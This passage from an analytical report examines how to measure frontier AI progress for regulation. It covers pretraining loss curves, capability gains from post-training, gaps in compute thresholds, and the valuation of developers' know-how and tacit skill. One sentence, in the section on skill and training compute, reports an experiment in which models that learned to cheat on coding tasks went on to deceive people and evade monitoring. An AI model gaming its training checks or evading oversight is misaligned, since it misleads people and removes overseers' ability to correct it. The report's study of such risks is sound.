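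The comparison requires each base model's loss at the end of pretraining and the finished model's score on a capability index. Outsiders have had the scores for years, but had few loss figures for the leading closed models until OpenAI published those for its models in November 2026.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. He concedes that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

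OpenAI calculated the loss of 13 base models on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76.

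Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The second line is fitted to only a few models. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

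In the flat stretch before the break, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

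### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, so it cannot separate larger runs from better designs and better data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same loss plotted against training FLOP. If the models since February used far more compute than the earlier ones, most of the break comes from ordinary scaling, and a compute threshold would detect it. If they used about the same amount, most of it comes from know-how.

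A LessWrong user, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that METR should have considered a more mundane explanation before the alarming possibility that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces their successors. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and then used the chips it had accumulated for a series of larger runs. There was enough time for this in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to have proved this hypothesis, but thinks any alternative must be shown to be better.

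A rough calculation shows how much the lull matters. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91, and by November 2026 OpenAI had reached 0.76, a fall of 0.15 in about three years and eight months, or 0.04 a year. This is about twice the rate METR found before the break and a quarter of the rate after it. If the research was steady, which this calculation cannot show, and only its use was delayed, 0.04 is closer to the true pace than either of METR's figures.

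If gw is right, OpenAI had know-how for up to two years before using it in a released model. A series of released models therefore shows when a company used its know-how, which may be well after the company acquired it.

The measurement may also be flawed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. The test also consists of code, so a developer who puts more code into the training mix will get a lower loss on code even if the model is no better at anything else.

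Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, it moved from a tokenizer with about 100,000 possible tokens to one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so the same file contains fewer of them and each is harder to guess. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, for a total of 900. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 900 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 900 but the average is 1.00. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early years look too flat. This could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could not by itself cause a break in February 2026, because the switch happened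 long before then.

Anthropic's figures are a partial check. On 4 December 2026 the company released its own loss curve. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

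This supports gw's view that much of OpenAI's sharp break reflects its earlier stagnation. It does not rule out a real acceleration at both companies, but neither curve shows how much of any acceleration would be due to AI doing research.

### Why benchmark scores did not jump as well

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026. This is odd, because a model that predicts text better should usually do better on tests too. Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as the text in which they reason before answering, and a company can improve this ability while the base model hardly changes. The improvement raises scores on the capability indices, where models can use output tokens flexibly, but it doesn't affect loss, which depends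 only on how well the base model predicts existing text.

Some invented numbers show how a smooth index could hide a break in loss:

| Year | Points from better use of output tokens | Points from better pretraining | Total rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 2026 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Pretraining contributes more than four times as much in the second year, but the index rises at the same speed.

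The weak point of this idea is that it requires a coincidence, with progress in using tokens slowing down just as pretraining speeds up. That could happen if a company moved researchers and chips from the first to the second, and METR believes that the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. Scoring the same models with a strict limit on output tokens could test it. If the note is right, the break of early 2026 should appear in those scores.

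Early evidence hints that such limits matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, and developers may not have trained their models for that kind of test.

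### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic published its curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so he argues that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

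The evidence is a set of models with similar losses and different scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists them as follows:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
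| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It relies mostly on internal benchmarks, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, so outsiders cannot reproduce it and should not mix its scores with public ones. But Epoch AI's public index gives a similar picture, scoring o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

The OpenAI models allow a simple calculation. GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, so a fall of 0.001 in loss was worth at most about 0.36 points. "At most" is appropriate because GPT-4.5 may have had better post-training as well. The loss of o3 was 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's:

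0.002 × (10 ÷ 0.028) ≈ 0.7 points

The actual difference between GPT-4o and o3 was 22 points, so loss explains about 3% of it. To gain all 22 points through pretraining at the same exchange rate, OpenAI would have had to bring the loss down to about 0.84. At its pace before 2026, that would have taken almost three years, but o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o.

Reinforcement learning may not have produced all of the other 97%, because the two models also differ in how long they reason before answering and perhaps in supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining may also have differed in quality despite the equal loss. For example, OpenAI could have added mathematics to the training data, which might barely change the loss on a test made of code. Kaplan also warns, in oaoage's account, that a developer can shift its loss figure by changing how it arranges training or formats the evaluation. The three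 Claude models are a smaller but cleaner example, since one company made them within about eight months and they gained 10 points with almost no change in loss.

### How much progress happens at equal loss

A few pairs of models can't show how large these gains usually are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the average with 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Because the weights of the base models are public too, Ivanov could calculate every loss on the same text and correct for differences between tokenizers. The equation was:

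capability score = a − b × loss + c × release date

Here b is how much a lower loss helps, and c is how much the score rises each year among models with the same loss. The estimate of c was 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at equal loss was 52% as fast as progress overall (6.9 ÷ 13.3), with an interval from 35% to 75%.

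Ivanov repeated the calculation with losses measured on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other texts, and the result barely changed. This addresses part of Ord's worry, because it suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for text in general when comparing open models. It doesn't show that OpenAI's curve would have the same shape on other text.

The date term includes everything that changed over time without lowering the loss, probably including some distillation and some tuning to benchmarks. The estimate excludes the jump that came with the first reasoning models, because every model in the sample already reasons before answering. Epoch found such a jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. This exclusion is probably one reason the share is about half here but nearly all of the gain between GPT-4o and o3.

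The share of progress that loss does not measure therefore varies too much for a regulator to correct for post-training with one fixed multiplier. It was very high at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025, around half for open models, and probably lower at OpenAI in 2026, when pretraining improved again.

Progress also sped up at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research. nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which had already sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier.

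If so, one of two well-funded rivals kept a large advantage in post-training for about a year. But Kaplan's figures only partly fit this account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 10 points higher, in February 2025. That is a rate of 15 points a year. Anthropic may have started benefiting from post-training earlier than the public scores suggest, though three models are too few to be sure.

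### Skill, training compute and computation at the time of use

Capability gains at equal pretraining loss have three main causes. Skill in reinforcement learning is the only intangible one. The other two are more compute for that stage of training and more compute for the finished model to use on each task.

Developers need skill to design good tasks, write checks that a model can't cheat, and keep a long training process stable. Mistakes can have serious consequences. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

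Skill and compute are hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to give steady "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of training adds about the same amount. Suppose a skilled team gains 3 points from each doubling and a less skilled team gains 1. If both increase their training eightfold, or three doublings, the skilled team gains 9 points and the other gains 3. A team whose training breaks down after one doubling can't use compute beyond that point.

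Some gains from compute can happen only once. A developer whose reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as its pretraining can increase that compute a hundredfold before the two are equal. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total compute budget, unless the developer cuts back on pretraining.

A user, or the company that runs the service, can apply more compute at the time of use without changing the model, by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best result, or work for hours with tools. More tokens require more compute, but how well the model uses them depends on its training. METR's note is about the latter, so it describes something that is at least partly skill.

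Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* discusses a simple way to check whether gains come from using more computation per task, which is to compare growth in the cost of running a model on a task with growth in the length of tasks it can complete. Suppose models go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks while the cost per task goes from $5 to $20. The cost per hour of work is still $5, as we would expect if longer tasks simply take more steps. If the cost per task had risen to $200, much of the improvement would have come from buying more computation. Redwood considers this an unlikely explanation for most recent progress.

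In practice all three causes arrived together. Epoch notes that developers expanded reinforcement learning, increased computation at the time of use and introduced written reasoning within the same few months. Separating their effects would take a comparison like this one, with invented scores for versions of one base model:

| Training method | Compute for reinforcement learning | Output tokens per task | Score |
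|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 unit | 10,000 | 130 |
| Old | 10 units | 10,000 | 135 |
| New | 10 units | 10,000 | 143 |
| New | 10 units | 100,000 | 150 |

More training compute adds 5 points, the better method 8 and longer reasoning 7, so the method's intangible contribution is 40% of the gain. As with data and model design, the shares would probably depend on the order in which the changes are made. Developers could run this comparison on their own models. Outsiders can vary the number of reasoning tokens, but they rarely have the intermediate model versions needed for the rest of the comparison.

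### What existing rules count

The EU and all three states include reinforcement learning when they add up a model's training compute, but even a large increase in it can change the total relatively little. For example, a developer might use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and at first only 1% of that for reinforcement learning. Raising the second figure a hundredfold would only double the total, from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model may then be far more capable, but its total would still be below the EU's threshold. The American threshold is ten times higher, and 凤凰网 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train.

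None of the four laws counts computation at the time of use. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early in 2025 that laws on frontier AI were written on the assumption that pretraining would remain the route to better models. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's losses in 2026 contradict. The warning about the laws still applies, because a model can improve through both pretraining and longer reasoning. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's threshold and the revoked American executive order also leave out computation at the time of use. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Ansari suggests that an ability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts.

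The omission creates an odd distinction in the EU, where the operations a model uses to generate text count if its developer will use the text for training, but not if the model generates the same text for a customer.

Adding use to the total would not be simple either, because the amounts that matter are tiny beside a training run. A model with 400 billion parameters that writes a million tokens on one task uses:

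2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁶ = 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A user who runs it a hundred times and keeps the best result uses 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about three days on a single A100 chip at its rated speed. The EU's threshold is 125,000 times larger. The developer also can't know before release how much computation each user will buy.

Benchmark results can reflect gains made after pretraining, and the European Commission may consider them when it decides whether to designate a model. But the same model can get different scores depending on how many tokens and attempts the tester allows, so a test that allows one attempt will miss a dangerous ability that appears only after a hundred.

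## Valuing know-how from spending and market value

Most of the measurements so far need figures that only developers have, such as pretraining losses or results at fixed compute. Economists have two ways to put a dollar value on know-how using published accounts. They can add up what a company spent to create it, or take what investors think the whole company is worth and subtract the value of everything else it owns. Anthropic made its accounts public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can now apply both methods to a frontier developer, and the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

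### Adding up what a company spent

Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel set out the cost method in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009). They counted spending as investment if a company makes it to produce more in later years. This includes buying a new lathe and paying an engineer to design a product, but official statistics treated most spending on intangibles, such as designs, as a running cost. The paper sorts this intangible spending into computerised information (software and databases), innovative property (research and designs) and economic competencies (brands, staff training and ways of organising work).

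They then had to judge how much of each kind of spending has lasting effects. For example, they counted 60% of advertising spending and 20% of managers' pay as investment, assuming that managers spend about a fifth of their time improving how the company works. They estimated that in 2003 the official American figures still left out about $800 billion a year of investment and more than $3 trillion of accumulated capital.

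To get from yearly investment to accumulated capital, they used the same equation that statisticians use for machines:

K(t) = (1 − δ)K(t−1) + I(t)

K is the stock of capital at the end of a year, I is the investment made during it, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the old stock's value lost each year. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel set δ at 20% for research, 33% for software, 40% for training and organisation, and 60% for brands, though they had little evidence for most of these rates.

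Suppose a young AI laboratory invests $1 billion in know-how in its first year, $3 billion in its second and $9 billion in its third:

| Year | Investment | Stock at 30% depreciation | Stock at 60% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | $3.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 3 | $9 billion | $11.6 billion | $10.4 billion |

Doubling the depreciation rate reduces the fast-growing laboratory's final stock by only about a tenth, because most of the investment is too recent to have lost much value. The rate matters far more in a mature company. If a company invests $9 billion every year, its stock eventually settles at I ÷ δ, which is $30 billion at 30% and $15 billion at 60%. For the laboratory, the choice of what to count as investment matters more than the rate. If only half of its spending created lasting know-how, its stock is half as large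 at either rate.

Know-how doesn't wear out, but it does become obsolete, and at an AI company this can happen quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If each model's sales fade at a constant rate and total revenue is steady, a model loses about 96% of its earning power in a year. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Older models therefore have a small share of current revenue partly because they launched when total revenue was much lower. Allowing for this growth reduces the estimated loss to about 51% a year. The methods behind a model should last longer than the model itself, since the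 company reuses them in the next one, so know-how seems likely to lose value more slowly, with 30% to 60% a year a reasonable range.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic divides its costs into a few large categories, and news reports give the figures for different periods:

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operating expenses | $3.4 billion | $12.65 billion | $17.0 billion |
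| Compute and infrastructure | $2.4 billion | $7.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Staff | $0.4 billion (assumed) | $2.1 billion (assumed) | $3.15 billion |

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports the figures for 2026. The 2025 figures come from Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, who relays a Reuters account of a draft of the filing. Dina also gives an operating loss of $2.98 billion for 2024 and says compute spending tripled from 2024 to 2025. These figures, together with the 2024 revenue of $386 million in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), are enough to work out the first two entries for 2024.

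None of these reports separates the cost of research from the cost of running Claude for customers, so an estimate of know-how needs several assumptions:

- Half of the compute spending went to research and development. The figures for OpenAI given earlier imply about 74% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.
- A fifth of that research compute went to final training runs, which a compute threshold already counts, so it is left out. This leaves 40% of all compute spending.
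- Half of staff costs paid for something lasting.
- In 2024 and 2025, staff made up the same share of costs other than compute as in the first half of 2026, which was 39%.
- Anything Anthropic invested before 2024 is small enough to ignore.

Investment was then $1.2 billion in 2024, $4.0 billion in 2025 and $5.2 billion in the first half of 2026. The second row below shows the resulting stock at the end of June 2026, with a narrower and a broader definition for comparison:

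| What counts as investment | Stock at 30% depreciation | Stock at 60% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Half of staff costs, no compute | $2.6 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Half of staff costs and 40% of compute | $9.2 billion | $8.0 billion |
| All staff costs and 50% of compute, including final runs | $13.4 billion | $11.7 billion |

As in the invented example, the depreciation rate has little effect, changing the estimate by 12–15%, whereas the definition of investment changes it about fivefold. If Anthropic published the split between research and customer service, that would improve the estimate more than any amount of work on depreciation would.

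The stock of know-how is also growing fast. Rijo's figures imply operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half. About $2.0 billion of that was a charge for matching employees' donations, which builds no know-how. If investment made up the same share of the rest as it did in the first half, the central estimate rises to between $11 billion and $13 billion by the end of September.

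Part of this rise may only reflect higher prices. Rijo quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went on short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. Researchers don't learn more from an experiment when the chips cost more, but the cost method still records a larger investment.

### Organisation capital and the productivity J-curve

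Organisation capital is know-how about working together, such as procedures, lines of responsibility and trusted relationships with suppliers. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, explain why it costs something to build. They draw on 1990 work by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A factory that buys flexible machinery gains little from it until it also changes who does which job, what it agrees with suppliers and how it rewards staff. These changes have to fit together, and someone has to work out how.

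Accountants do not list this work separately, so economists use a rule of thumb. Crouzet and colleagues treat 30% of a company's selling, general and administrative expenses as intangible investment and accumulate it over time. For American public companies, the resulting stock is about as large as their physical assets.

The rule works poorly for Anthropic, whose accounts don't have the spending category it uses. The nearest equivalent is all spending except compute, and 30% of that is $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026. But that spending includes $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written before the filing became public, this line includes the share that cloud companies keep when they sell Claude to their own customers. Those payments bring in sales but don't improve the organisation.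 Excluding the whole line lowers the estimate to $1.5 billion.

A constant depreciation rate also describes organisation capital poorly. Crouzet and colleagues note that intangible assets can lose value abruptly, for example when key employees leave or a scandal breaks. If an important team resigned, the equation would still depreciate its know-how at 30% a year.

Companies usually invest in organisation capital well before they benefit from it, which distorts their measured productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe the pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a year. One year, 20 of them stop to redesign the production process, and output falls to 80. Measured productivity drops by a fifth, although the company has gained an asset. The next year all 100 go back to work and make 115 units. Productivity now looks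 better than it is, because nobody counts the new process as an input. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure when they included the intangible investment that accompanied computers.

Under the central assumptions, the same correction turns Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion in the first half of 2026 into a profit of $2.8–3.7 billion. It adds back the $5.2 billion of costs that were investment and subtracts the $0.8–1.6 billion in value that the company's older know-how lost. If investment stopped growing, the correction would disappear as depreciation gradually caught up with investment.

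A developer can look weakest to a regulator while it is learning the most, as may have happened during OpenAI's two-year lull in pretraining.

### Data and compute in the national accounts

National accounts are the official statistics from which governments calculate GDP. Under their international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, software has counted as investment since the 1993 edition and research since the 2008 edition. The 2025 edition adds data, if the owner uses it in production for more than a year. Companies rarely sell their data, so statisticians normally value it at what it cost to produce. They count the work of collecting, organising and storing information, but give no value to the facts themselves.

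The cost method suits some training data better than others. If a developer pays experts $100 million to write and check problems, the accounts should show an asset of about that size. Choosing well among free web pages may cost almost nothing. The 80 short training runs in which the Olmo team compared mathematics sources would have cost at most about $100,000 in computing, at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed. Yet a text-selection method with a compute multiplier of 1.8, such as the one in the Apple study, saves $800,000 on a training run that costs $1 million, and the same amount on every later run of that size. The cost method records none of these savings.

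Bontadini and colleagues go further and ask where AI as a whole belongs in the accounts. They treat it as a combination of software, data and compute, and divide what companies spend on it by purpose:

| Spending | Example | Treatment in official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Building software, data or models in-house | A developer trains a model | Investment in principle, though data is still poorly measured |
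| AI services for current work | A law firm has a model summarise contracts | Running cost, though in effect it rents someone else's capital |
| AI services for building something lasting | A bank fine-tunes a model through a cloud service | Should be part of the bank's own investment, but usually a running cost |
| Reorganising and retraining | A hospital redesigns its admissions around AI | Outside the official accounts |

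Under this scheme, an intangible asset can still get most of its value from compute. Suppose a developer rents $1 billion worth of chip time and trains a model. The cloud company owns the chips, so they count as its physical capital. The rent is part of the cost of producing the model, so the model should appear in the accounts as the developer's intangible asset, worth at least $1 billion. Both entries are correct because the chips and the model are different assets, but nearly all of the model's value comes from compute. In the central estimate for Anthropic, payments for compute make up about 70% of the investment for the first half of 2026, even though the estimate leaves out final training runs.

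Bontadini and colleagues explain that, under the 2025 rules, hardware that a customer rents on a long contract for its exclusive use counts as the customer's own capital if the customer bears the risk of operating it. Ordinary pay-per-use services do not qualify. Franzen reports that one of Anthropic's equipment leases involves about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. If that lease meets the test and a rival buys the same computing by the hour, Anthropic's accounts will show far more capital than the rival's, even if their researchers do identical work.

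Bontadini and colleagues also propose a way to track the price of AI. They divide what customers pay by an index of what the best models can do, so the price halves if capability doubles while the fee stays the same. They designed the measure to capture every improvement, whether from chips, model design or data, because these work together. That makes it useful for studying how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from know-how.

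### Working back from market value

The market method avoids deciding what counts as investment. Robert Hall explained the reasoning in *The Stock Market and Capital Accumulation* (2001). In a competitive industry, nobody should pay much more for a company than it would cost to build another one like it. If the company is worth more than its buildings, machines and money in the bank, it must own something else:

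intangible capital = value of shares + debt − physical assets − financial assets

Building quickly is expensive, which can make a working factory worth more than its parts. Even after allowing for this, Hall found that American companies in the 1990s were worth far more than their physical capital, and concluded that they had accumulated large amounts of intangible capital.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang used a statistical version of this approach in *Intangible Assets: Computers and Organizational Capital* (2002). Across large American companies, a dollar of ordinary physical capital was associated with roughly a dollar of market value, and a dollar of computers with around ten. They attributed the difference to investments in training and new ways of working, which companies with many computers had usually also made. Companies that combined computers with teamwork and decentralised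 decisions had especially high values. Comparing many companies in the same years also removes the effect of swings in the whole stock market, which is impossible with only one company.

Before Anthropic listed its shares, media reports cited in Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, suggested a value between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The calculation below uses the midpoint, $1.75 trillion, and again needs assumptions:

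- Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and similar assets before the sale, as calculated in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.
- The $1.75 trillion does not include money raised in the share sale, so there are no proceeds to subtract.
- Physical assets are worth $100 billion. This is a guess, since none of the reports gives a figure. Leased equipment should make little difference, because a company records a debt of similar size beside it.
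- The convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, count as shares already, and other debt is ignored.

The remainder is:

1,750 − 131 − 100 ≈ $1,520 billion

The cost method gave $11–13 billion, and better assumptions could not close the gap between that and the $1,520 billion. Anthropic's total operating expenses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 are about $50 billion. Even if all of it had gone into know-how and none of that know-how had become obsolete, it would account for less than 4% of the larger figure.

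Some of the gap may be a real return on research, because a successful method can be worth far more than it cost to find. But investors are also paying for expected profits. If they want a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 5% a year forever, a value of $1,520 billion requires about $76 billion of profit next year (1,520 × (0.10 − 0.05)). Franzen puts Anthropic's operating income for the first half of 2026 at $1.6 billion, even before deducting share-based pay and some donations. Much of the hoped-for profit must therefore come from models that do not exist yet. According to Rijo, Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure.

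Market power also adds to the figure. If customers find it hard to switch, or few rivals offer an equally good model, a company can earn more than a competitive return without knowing anything its rivals don't. Rijo reports that Anthropic's "net revenue retention" was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The accounts cannot show how much of that growth is due to a better product and how much to habit or a lack of alternatives.

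Part of the remainder is even the value of access to compute. Franzen notes that Anthropic has at times wanted more computing than cloud companies would sell it. When chips are scarce, a multi-year contract for computing at a low price is a valuable asset. The calculation doesn't include that contract among physical or financial assets, so it counts the contract's value as "intangible capital".

The price investors will pay also depends on their mood. Nolan reports that some investors thought Anthropic could be worth as much as $2.4 trillion once trading began. The remainder would be about $2.17 trillion at that price and about $1.27 trillion at the bottom of the target range, $1.5 trillion, even though Anthropic's researchers would know the same things in either case.

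Investors' optimism also increased the reported costs. Nolan reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge because the convertible notes had risen in value. An estimate of AI research spending based on the net loss would therefore mostly measure how much investors' expectations had risen.

### Why dollars do not measure capability or danger

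If two companies each spend $1 billion on research, the cost method assigns them the same stock of know-how, even if one finds a method with a compute multiplier of 3 and the other finds nothing. The transformer is an extreme case. The largest model in the original paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, which would cost about $16 at Heim and Koessler's rental price. Adding the paper's other models, failed experiments and the researchers' salaries would raise the cost a great deal, but the total would still not reflect what the invention later made possible.

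Market value can fall as danger rises. When a training secret leaks, it is worth less to the company that found it, but more people can use it to build a capable model. A developer that gives away a powerful model may earn nothing from it, but anyone with enough chips can run it.

Investors also value abilities by what customers will pay for them. Writing software makes a lot of money, but helping someone design a pathogen has very few lawful buyers, so a model could gain the ability to help design pathogens with almost no effect on its developer's share price. Revenue figures do not separate harmful uses from harmless ones either. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules, though some of those breaches were probably minor.

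## Assessing tacit skill and organisational capability

A developer's accounts show what it paid its researchers, but not whether they can rescue a training run that starts to go wrong. That ability is partly tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but haven't written down. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied how such skill moves between laboratories, mostly by following rivals who tried to copy a device that already worked. The speed of copying matters for compute-based oversight because a small developer that acquires a leader's skill can build a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold.

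### Lasers and bombs

The idea of tacit skill comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to explain how.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days. Collins interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he found that had built one or were trying to, and at five laboratories in North America. Several laboratories had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Those that succeeded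 had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build it.

Secrecy was part of the problem. One scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. But the experts often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be cut very precisely. A British group found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

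In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains one reason attempts to build a laser failed. People who worked from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one too. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a later case in which Western physicists needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge.

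Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb by early 1943, and the first plans for the Los Alamos laboratory allowed for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, because tasks that had looked like routine engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles, turned out to be very hard. Designers in the 1980s had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on judgement about when to trust them, and a new designer took about five years to become useful.

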